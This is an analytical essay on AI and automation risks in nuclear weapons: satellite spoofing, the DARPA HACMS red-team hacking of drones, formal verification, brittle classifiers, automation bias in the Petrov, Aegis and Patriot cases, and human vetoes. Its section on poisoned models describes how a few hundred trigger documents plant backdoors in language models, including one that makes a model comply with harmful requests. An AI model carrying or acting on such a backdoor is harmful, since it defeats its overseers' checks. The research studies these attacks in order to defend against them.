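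If a launcher's crew enter a starting position that is two kilometres off, the missile will miss by roughly two kilometres. The miss caused by an error in direction grows with distance, and an error of one sixtieth of a degree puts the missile nearly two kilometres off after 10,000 kilometres. A silo doesn't have this problem because it doesn't move and surveyors measured its position long ago. The crew of a mobile launcher can get much of the same protection by firing from a place surveyed in advance.

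Governments publish little about guidance, and much of what circulates about Russian and Chinese missiles comes from analysts who don't say how they know.

| Country | Documented | Reported, without official detail |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inertial guidance on Minuteman III, inertial with star sightings on Trident II, inertial with terrain matching on the AGM-86B nuclear cruise missile | No GPS receiver on the B61-12 guided bomb. The navigation of the new LRSO missile is secret |
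| Russia | Satellite receivers in wreckage of the Kh-101, the conventional twin of the nuclear Kh-102 cruise missile | GLONASS corrections on the Kh-102 and on some submarine-launched missiles |
| China | Its own satellite system, BeiDou, which frees its forces from GPS | BeiDou or star corrections on mobile missiles such as the DF-26 and DF-41 |
| India | Precise inertial units on the longer-range Agni missiles, with a second navigation system as backup | Satellite corrections through that second system |
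| Pakistan | Terrain and image matching on the Babur cruise missile, which the military says can hit its target without GPS | BeiDou corrections on some ballistic missiles |

The United States seems to rely on satellites least. Its Air Force has described two versions of the AGM-86 missile, a nuclear one that uses terrain matching and a conventional one, now retired, that used GPS. The nuclear version doesn't rely on GPS partly because it entered service years before GPS was complete, and partly because planners of a nuclear missile have to assume that satellites may be unavailable.

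Pakistan's statement that its Babur missile can work without GPS suggests that the missile normally uses GPS, which belongs to the United States. Concern about relying on another country's system also helps explain why China and India built their own satellite navigation systems.

Even where the reports are right, satellite corrections mostly improve a missile's accuracy and don't determine whether it can reach its target area. Hagerott asks what would happen if an enemy redirected a nuclear missile towards an ally. False satellite signals couldn't redirect a missile with no satellite receiver, such as a Minuteman. They are a more realistic threat to a cruise missile that flies for many hours and corrects its course by satellite. How far they could divert it depends on whether its designers kept an independent inertial check. If they did, a false signal might push the missile into the next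 valley or the next town, but sending it to another country would be hard unless the target was near a border.

Besides guiding weapons, GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. A country that shot some down to disrupt its enemy's guided bombs would also damage part of the enemy's system for recognising a nuclear attack, and might appear to be preparing one itself.

### Replacing satellites with cameras and maps

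Designers who can't trust satellites can give a weapon other ways to find its position. Mignone's paper proposes a "cascade" of four methods. The drone first compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground. If that fails, it uses terrain matching, and then a map of small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field. It uses inertial navigation only if the other three methods fail.

Mignone built a simulation that runs in a web browser and reports one flight of 25 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under complete cloud cover. The drone tried to find its position 44 times:

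| Method | Typical error assumed | Times used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 6 metres | 0 | Cloud, changes of light and season |
| Terrain matching | 28 metres | 31 | Flat ground |
| Magnetic map | 95 metres | 10 | No detailed public map of the world |
| Inertial only | Grows with time | 3 | Drift |

The cascade found a position 93% of the time, but that result mostly reflects the numbers Mignone put into the program. Terrain matching ought to be nearly useless at Pratas, which is a ring of reef with one low island, because over water a radar altimeter measures only the surface of the sea. It succeeded 31 times in the run because the program gives it a 78% chance at each attempt, which would predict about 34 successes. Mignone says plainly that the run isn't a flight test, and the program leaves out spoofing and other enemy interference.

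Layering navigation methods is still sensible, because cloud can block a camera's view without affecting the magnetic field. Mignone also points out that the more a vehicle does on its own, the more it depends on its navigation. This matters for human control because a remote pilot who sees the wrong coastline on the screen can question the GPS position, whereas a vehicle that nobody is watching will act on it.

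Tomahawk missiles were already using conventional programs to compare camera images with stored pictures in 1986. Learned models can often recognise a place in different light or a different season, when conventional programs fail. But they can also produce a confident wrong match for reasons nobody can trace, and an enemy may be able to corrupt them through their training data. Jamming can't disrupt image matching, but snow, smoke or a new housing estate might.

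The RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026) reposts an argument that successful jamming is speeding up the arrival of weapons with no human in the loop. The argument is an opinion from social media, and it conflates jamming satellite signals with jamming the radio link to the operator. Jamming satellite signals gives designers a reason to fit cameras and maps, but a drone that navigates by camera to a target chosen by a person is under no less human control than one that uses GPS. Jamming the radio link cuts off the operator, which gives designers a reason to let the drone pick out the target itself.

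Nuclear weapons need less accuracy than the drones in Ukraine, so there should be less pressure to use learned models in them. Better inertial units, star trackers and ordinary terrain matching will usually be accurate enough. Camera images would be an especially poor choice for a missile like Burevestnik, which is supposed to fly after other nuclear weapons have already struck. By then the cities in its stored pictures might be burning or gone and smoke could hide the rest, while the height of the hills would have changed much less.

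Designers would be most tempted to use a learned model when the target moves, as with a mobile launcher or the carrier groups that Poseidon may be meant to attack. If the model had to recognise the target, it would be doing more than navigation, and an error could change what the weapon attacks.

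## Hacked software and poisoned AI models

A weapon that recognised its own targets could attack the wrong one if an enemy hacked its software, if someone corrupted its training data, or if the model made a mistake without any interference. Hagerott mentions all three dangers in one sentence about Poseidon, but they are easier to judge separately because they require different access and have different remedies.

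| Failure | What an attacker needs | Points of control at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into ordinary software | A way in, such as a radio, a maintenance port or a supplier's part, and usually a flaw to exploit | Any that depend on software, including arming and recall |
| Data poisoning | A chance to add or alter training examples, often long before launch | The course, if a learned model steers or picks targets; the launch decision, if one interprets warnings of attack |
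| Model failure | Nothing, since there is no attacker | The same as for data poisoning |

Only intrusion could affect a weapon without a learned model, and nobody has shown publicly that Poseidon has one.

### Breaking into a helicopter

The best public evidence on intrusion comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Hagerott mentions it as a sign that drones are vulnerable but leaves out its results.

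Many break-ins exploit small programming errors. For example, a program may reserve memory for a short message but never check the message's length, so a longer one overwrites the neighbouring memory. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an attempt to build vehicles whose software provably lacks such errors. DARPA hired professional hackers as a "red team" to attack the vehicles before and after the work. The hackers had no physical access at first, but they could read all the source code and design documents.

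The red team first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The larger vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team got in within an hour and could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked. An intruder who did this to a nuclear-armed vehicle would control its course, and its owners would be unable to recall it.

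The researchers then rebuilt much of the software around seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of the memory each program can use. Its developers had proved mathematically that its 10,000 lines of code do what their specification requires, and that a program in one compartment cannot change anything in another unless the designers allow it. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, and a computer checks every step.

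The researchers also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials and eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The owners of a recallable weapon would want the second guarantee for its receiver.

The red team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter and failed to break in. In the next round, the researchers gave the team full control of the compartment that ran the camera on each of the two vehicles. The team could wreck the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

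*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 test in which the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer during the flight. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since.

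### What the proofs leave out

The red team had six weeks, but a government that wanted to break into a nuclear weapon could spend years. The proofs are better evidence than the failed attacks because they cover every possible input. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that comes with a proof of correctness. When a researcher tested many compilers with random programs, he found errors in CompCert too, all of them in parts that the proof did not cover or in its assumptions about the hardware.

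The HACMS researchers assumed that the hardware worked. Proofs about software would not have prevented the failure of the Snark's destruct system, which was caused by voltage that was too low. The researchers also left some software unproved, including the commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer, and did not prove that the whole vehicle was secure.

Stolen credentials are a more serious gap, because even a nuclear weapon with flawless software would obey a thief who had the right codes. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward defence against someone who steals that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly notes that a properly formed message can still do harm if the communication rules allow it.

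Labor costs have limited the method's use. Writing seL4 took about two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and developing tools and methods took another nine. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) still calls the cost of such work substantial and recommends proving only selected parts. The HACMS autopilot never came into wide use, though DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. A nuclear weapon seems a good candidate for such proofs, since it needs fairly little software to follow a planned route, few people would object to the expense, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

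### Can code check code?

Hagerott also objects in principle to using code to check code, which the essay calls costly and, according to some, impossible because of the *halting problem*. Hagerott describes this problem as the question of when a computer can stop searching for a virus, which is not quite what Alan Turing showed in 1936.

Turing's result concerns a checker that could examine any program, along with its input, and always say correctly whether the program would eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that such a checker, $H$, exists. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $P$, asks $H$ what $P$ would do if it received its own text as input, and does the opposite:

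$$D(P)=\begin{cases}\text{runs forever} & \text{if } H \text{ says that } P(P) \text{ stops}\\ \text{stops} & \text{if } H \text{ says that } P(P) \text{ runs forever}\end{cases}$$

When $D$ receives its own text as input, it runs forever if $H$ predicts that it will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that it will run forever. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. A later theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. No virus scanner can therefore catch every possible malicious program without raising false alarms.

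The result rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts down from ten and then stops will stop. The proof of seL4 is much longer, but it also concerns a single program, which was written with the proof in mind. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding one, because the computer only has to go through a finite list of steps.

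Engineers have two other ways around the problem. They can write software in a deliberately limited language that cannot express every possible computation, as the HACMS researchers did for much of their code. They can also allow the checker to return inconclusive results and install only the programs it approves. This will exclude some harmless programs, but that is a minor drawback on a nuclear weapon.

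Hagerott's objection does apply to unfamiliar code from outside suppliers, since no scanner is guaranteed to find everything hidden in it. The HACMS researchers avoided that problem by proving only that the camera software couldn't reach anything important, rather than trying to prove it harmless.

A proof of this kind is much less useful for a learned model. Engineers could prove that a program multiplies the model's numbers correctly. But to prove that the model recognises aircraft carriers, they would first need an exact definition of what a carrier looks or sounds like, and they use a learned model largely because they lack one.

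### How little poison is enough?

Someone who corrupts a model's training data doesn't need a programming error to exploit, because the harm is in what the model learns. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents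 containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training text.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

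The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. In smaller experiments, they taught one model to switch from English to German and another to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A year later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make poison stronger. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists they collected contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt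 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their experiment with images is closer to target recognition. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, but 500 of the training images, showing the digits 0 to 4, had a white patch in the corner and were labelled as 7. They then put the patch on digits that the network had only seen with correct labels, and it misread 9.8% of them as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 normal images of the digits 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

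If the network trains only on the poisoned images of 0 to 4, it can fit the wrong labels by learning to classify those shapes as 7s, without using the patch. If it also trains on the same shapes without a patch and with correct labels, only the patch can account for the difference in labels.

Clarke and colleagues and Souly and colleagues don't contradict each other about clean data, because they used it differently. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on poisoned examples together with clean ones that closely resembled them, while Souly and colleagues did the clean training afterwards. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding unrelated data weakened the effect.

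Their result is a problem for anyone who inspects training data in batches. An inspector could train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong and approve it, even though the same batch would create a backdoor once engineers combined it with the rest of the data. The effect was strongest when the data was mostly clean and all of one kind, as a weapons laboratory's data would probably be.

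### From language models to torpedoes

These results apply only partly to weapons. Language models learn from the public web, where anyone can post a document. Russia would more likely train a model to recognise carriers on recordings made by its own submarines, so an attacker would need access to those recordings or to the people who label them. If Russian engineers instead downloaded and adapted a general-purpose model, an enemy could poison that model without access to a Russian laboratory, but would have to guess which model the engineers would choose.

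A military data set would also be much smaller than the web, so people might check every example. They would probably notice a 3 labelled as a 7, but they could not detect the problem in the number lists, which look harmless. That trick, however, worked because the model that wrote the lists and the model that learned from them had started out identical.

The attacker then has to put the trigger in front of the weapon's sensors. Researchers at New York University showed in 2017 that this is possible in principle, by training a model that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. A navy could mark its own ships more easily than someone else's, so a poisoned weapon would be more likely to ignore a real target than to attack one the enemy had chosen. That failure would worry the weapon's owners more than anyone else. Making the weapon mistake a neutral ship for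 a carrier would be harder but far more dangerous.

Poisoning a model that only navigates would achieve less than poisoning one that identifies targets. The vehicle can compare the navigation model's position estimate with that of its inertial unit and reject a sudden jump, but it has no similar independent check on whether a ship is a carrier. Poisoned data also could not arm the warhead or block a recall order unless the designers had let a learned model control those functions, and there is no obvious reason to do so.

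### Mistakes without an enemy

Even without an attacker, a learned model can fail when it meets a situation unlike its training data, and it may give no sign that anything is wrong. Hruby and Miller (2021) call this "brittle failure" in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The reason lies partly in how many of these models produce their answers. A typical classifier gives each possible label a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

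$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities add up to one whatever the input. Suppose a model has only the labels "carrier", "tanker" and "fishing boat", and a sound unlike any in its training data produces scores of 9, 4 and 3. The model reports a carrier with 99% confidence. The figure means only that "carrier" fits better than the other two labels, and the sound could have come from an icebreaker. Engineers can add a label for "none of these" or train a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but both methods depend on examples of such inputs.

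War would produce many unfamiliar inputs. A carrier's crew expecting an attack might change the ship's speed and formation and switch off equipment they normally run, while explosions and damaged ships filled the water with noise. Recordings from peacetime patrols would contain little of this. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the same problem for models that might advise leaders. Hardly any data from nuclear crises exists, so a model trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals.

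Long missions add to the danger. A torpedo that classified one sound a minute for 77 hours would make 4,620 classifications. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the torpedo would make about five mistakes and have only a 1% chance of making none. Designers could require several matching results before an attack, which would filter out random errors but help much less if the model misclassified an unfamiliar ship the same way every time.

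### Why testing is not enough

Tests can show how a system usually behaves, but it takes a great many of them to show that a failure is rare. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Testers would need about 3,000 perfect tests to show that a weapon goes wrong less than once in a thousand missions. American intelligence had counted 11 Poseidon trials by 2022. Even if all of them were complete and perfect missions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24%. The tests would also have to resemble a real war to show much about how the weapon would behave in one.

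Simulations can supply millions of extra tests. Hruby and Miller expect nuclear systems to need simulated data because real data is limited. Simulation works well where engineers understand the physics, as with the heat of a rocket launch. A simulated crisis is much less trustworthy, because its designers can include only the surprises they have thought of.

Engineers can work out from an ordinary nuclear missile's guidance program what the missile will do in conditions that no test has covered, such as a nuclear war. They have to rely much more on tests to predict what a large learned model will do.

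Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that testing such models properly is hard and will probably require new tools. In the talk, Lin describes AI, in deliberately cynical terms, as something that works most of the time for reasons its users don't fully understand, and fails at times they can't predict, often without their knowing. Lin thinks this is acceptable for many purposes, including some nuclear ones such as predicting when parts will need maintenance. This level of unreliability would not be acceptable in a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

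An AI model can work properly and still give a wrong answer if its input data is false. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and it showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic training tape contains the same data as an attack. Only a person or system with outside information could have detected the error. A better model would not have helped, and leaders might have trusted its wrong answer more.

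### Isolation, clean data and simple backups

The most obvious defence against intrusion is to keep the weapon off networks. DARPA says that isolation and obscurity once protected many military computers. But Fisher and colleagues point out that people still occasionally connect supposedly isolated computers to update them, often with a USB stick. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Isolation does leave an attacker fewer ways in, and since most of these are through workshops and suppliers, the owners can concentrate their guards there. It does not help if someone has already poisoned the AI model or if the model makes mistakes on its own.

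Controlling the training data helps protect a model against poisoning. A laboratory could record its own data, keep a history of every example, have two people check each label, and test the complete set as well as each batch. But strict control leaves less data. A navy that uses only its own recordings will have fewer examples of unusual conditions, so its model may be harder to poison but more likely to fail even without an attack.

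The most promising defence is a simple backup that doesn't learn and can override the rest of the system. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave the helicopter a "geofence", a small program that keeps it inside a permitted area whatever its other software does. They proved the program correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In tests, the helicopter stayed inside the area even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera came with malware already installed.

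A nuclear weapon could carry a similar program that disarmed the warhead if the vehicle left a planned corridor. This backup would limit the damage from a hacked autopilot, a poisoned model or an accidental error, because it works regardless of why the vehicle left the corridor. However, it needs a reliable position. If it used the same false satellite signals as the autopilot, it would put the corridor in the wrong place. On Poseidon it would have to use the inertial unit and allow for a few kilometres of drift, which is still accurate enough to keep the vehicle away from most countries that are not its target.

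A geofence can limit where the weapon may attack, but neither it nor any other simple program can reliably distinguish a carrier from a tanker. In a crowded sea, a geofence might therefore not protect a neutral ship. Hruby and Miller considered fully autonomous nuclear weapons so risky that they recommended a ban until the technology was better understood and proven. Learned models have improved greatly since then, but real wartime data is still scarce. A government can avoid poisoned data and model failure altogether by aiming such a weapon only at fixed places, because the weapon then doesn't need a learned model.

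## Operators with a veto: the 1983 false alarm, Aegis and Patriot

No simple program can tell a carrier from a tanker, so designers may want a person who can overrule the machine. Armed forces have relied on such people for decades, with widely varying results. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly doubted a computer's warning of nuclear attack, but in 2003 American soldiers trusted mistaken computer output and shot down two friendly aircraft.

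### Petrov's night shift

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and a red screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported another launch, then three more, and changed the alert from a launch to a missile strike, as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

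Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm a launch, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Radar operators told Petrov that they had seen nothing either. Their report was weak evidence at first, because ground radar would not have detected the missiles until minutes later, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out.

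Petrov also had reasons for doubt that did not come from sensors. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and a real one would hardly have begun with only five missiles. The satellite system had entered service just nine months earlier, and people knew it gave false alarms. The alert had also supposedly passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and Petrov wasn't sure that was possible.

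No rule limited how long Petrov could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. Thirty years later, he put the odds that the alarm had been real at 50-50. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

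### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that a warning system catches 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.00001}{0.99\times0.00001+0.001\times0.99999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. Over 100,000 days, which is 274 years, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one real one.

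Even if better sensors cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, an alarm would still mean just a 9% chance of attack. The political situation can matter far more. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that day was 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system would mean a 91% chance. An officer who considers the political situation before believing the screen is therefore using information needed to judge what the alarm means.

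A second source of evidence also helps. Suppose another sensor detects 90% of real attacks and reports an attack 5% of the time when there is none. If it confirms the alarm, the 1% chance of attack rises to about 15%, and if it shows nothing, the chance drops to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the two sensors make their mistakes independently, whereas two computers that process the same satellite data will often be wrong together.

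### Did Petrov stop a war?

According to the BBC, Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The first alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov couldn't have suppressed it and could only add his opinion that it was false. Officers at three higher command centres could have reached the same conclusion without him.

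Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. Until then, they could at most have sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order and let a backup command post issue one if explosions had killed the leaders. Podvig's account is the more convincing because it explains how the whole chain worked, although the surviving evidence is mostly memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

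Petrov had no veto in the strict sense. He gave good advice to people who had time to use it, and the procedure did not require them to act on a warning alone.

Other Soviet officers caught mistakes too. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. The staff of all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

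Podvig thinks the equipment's poor reputation helped. Operators expected it to malfunction, so they treated odd signals as malfunctions. That habit could have led them to dismiss a real attack, but better equipment also carries a risk, because people may check it less carefully when it does fail.

### A key on an Aegis ship

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships against air attack. It has an automatic mode because a crew may have very little time to respond to an incoming missile. Hagerott, who served as a combat systems officer on an Aegis ship, recalls in the Dakota Digital Academy essay that he saw the computer act on its own and turned an analogue key that cut off the firing signal. He doesn't give the ship or date, or say whether the computer was making a mistake. His account is decent evidence that the key worked, but it doesn't show that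 a person would turn it in time when it mattered.

Turning the key interrupts the signal that the weapons need to fire. If the key physically breaks the circuit, as Hagerott's description suggests, a hacker who controlled the software could not close it again. The officer also stands next to the key and can see whether the system has stopped.

A remote veto over a vehicle requires a new order, which must pass through five steps. Someone must write the order and prove that it is genuine, a transmitter must send it, the vehicle must receive it, the onboard computer must accept it, and a mechanism must carry it out. If each step works 99% of the time, the veto works 95% of the time. If damage and jamming reduce each step to 90%, the veto works only 59% of the time. In 1956, the Snark missile's controllers failed at the last step.

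The key that lets a ship's crew block a launch can't stop a missile that has already left the launcher, and it doesn't help if the crew don't realise they should turn it. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

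### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky may be full of friendly aircraft.

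On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

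The crew tried to check whether the aircraft was friendly by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer with a code, but they got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider airspace.

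The inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria. Programmers had based them on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, so they were broad enough that an aircraft coming in to land could match them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been heading for the crew's own radar. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

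Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that they could leave the system in automatic mode but take a second look before it could fire. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

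There was no ballistic missile, but in Hawley's account the interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says more simply that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The officer believed he was in the loop because he expected to decide separately whether to fire. But the batteries' mode put him only on the loop, and his order removed the one remaining barrier to launch. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that labels like "human-in-the-loop" are a poor guide to how weapons behave, partly because one weapon can switch between modes; Patriot had that problem without any modern AI.

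Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley disagreed and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

### Training people to trust the computer

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, in which three airmen died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success but found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to the conditions. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days when those nine missile engagements took place. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have created as many false targets as real ones. As with the nuclear alarm, a small error rate matters greatly because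 real attacks are rare.

Operators were supposed to catch such errors, but the Army had trained them to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation.

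Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley had warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a senior member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

Hawley describes the crews' behaviour as *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. He mostly blames the organisation. The operators did what their training and commanders encouraged, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people.

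Boredom makes the bias worse. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. People lose track of what a machine is doing when they only watch it, and they need time to catch up when something goes wrong. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

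Hawley still supports automatic defences against attacks with many missiles at once, because people would be too slow. After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This largely took Patriot out of the war, because getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Lack of time would not justify skipping a second check on Poseidon, since the torpedo takes days to reach its target.

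The Army afterwards added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

### When there is no time to disagree

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that time pressure can leave only a "procedural façade of control", in which a person approves each decision but can't realistically reject one. The operator sees the machine's suggestion immediately, but finding evidence against it takes effort. Operators also have a reason to defer to the machine, because they will probably be blamed if they wrongly overrule it but can blame it if they follow bad advice.

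The paper's main example is the reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told journalists that one system had raised the number of proposed targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a different system, mainly to check that the target was male. That check would catch few of the system's errors, which reportedly affected about 10% of cases. The paper relies on these press reports and general psychology, and includes no experiment of its own. The Patriot inquiries are firmer evidence because investigators had flight data, wreckage and witnesses, but two incidents can't show how common automation bias is.

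Amoroso and colleagues also question the idea that AI would give leaders more time during a nuclear alert. A model might recognise an attack sooner, but its rare mistakes could be catastrophic, so people would have to check its answer. If the model saved two minutes and the check took three, leaders would have a minute less than they would without it. The check would also be harder if nobody could tell why the model had raised the alarm.

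Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process at the most important decisions, commanders to settle in advance who is responsible for what, and instructors to teach scepticism as well as procedure. These measures would have helped the Patriot crews. But an incoming missile limits how long a crew can take to decide, and a sceptical operator still needs another source of information to check the computer against.

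### What makes a veto real

A person can use a veto only if they have time to think, information that doesn't come from the machine they are judging, training that covers the machine's mistakes, and a switch that still works when other things have failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had almost nothing that would have helped them realize they should.

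The owners of an uncrewed nuclear vehicle would be in a very different position after launch:

| Condition | Patriot crew facing the Tornado | Poseidon | Burevestnik | Uncrewed bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About one minute | Three days or more on a long voyage | About 15 hours on a flight like the one Russia claims | Several hours |
| Independent information | Very little | Plenty about the crisis, probably none about the vehicle | Plenty about the crisis, none about the missile unless it transmits | Both, while the radio works |
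| Training | Drills that encouraged trust in the computer | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Working switch | Yes | None known, and radio can't reach it at full depth | None known | Radio order, while the radio works |

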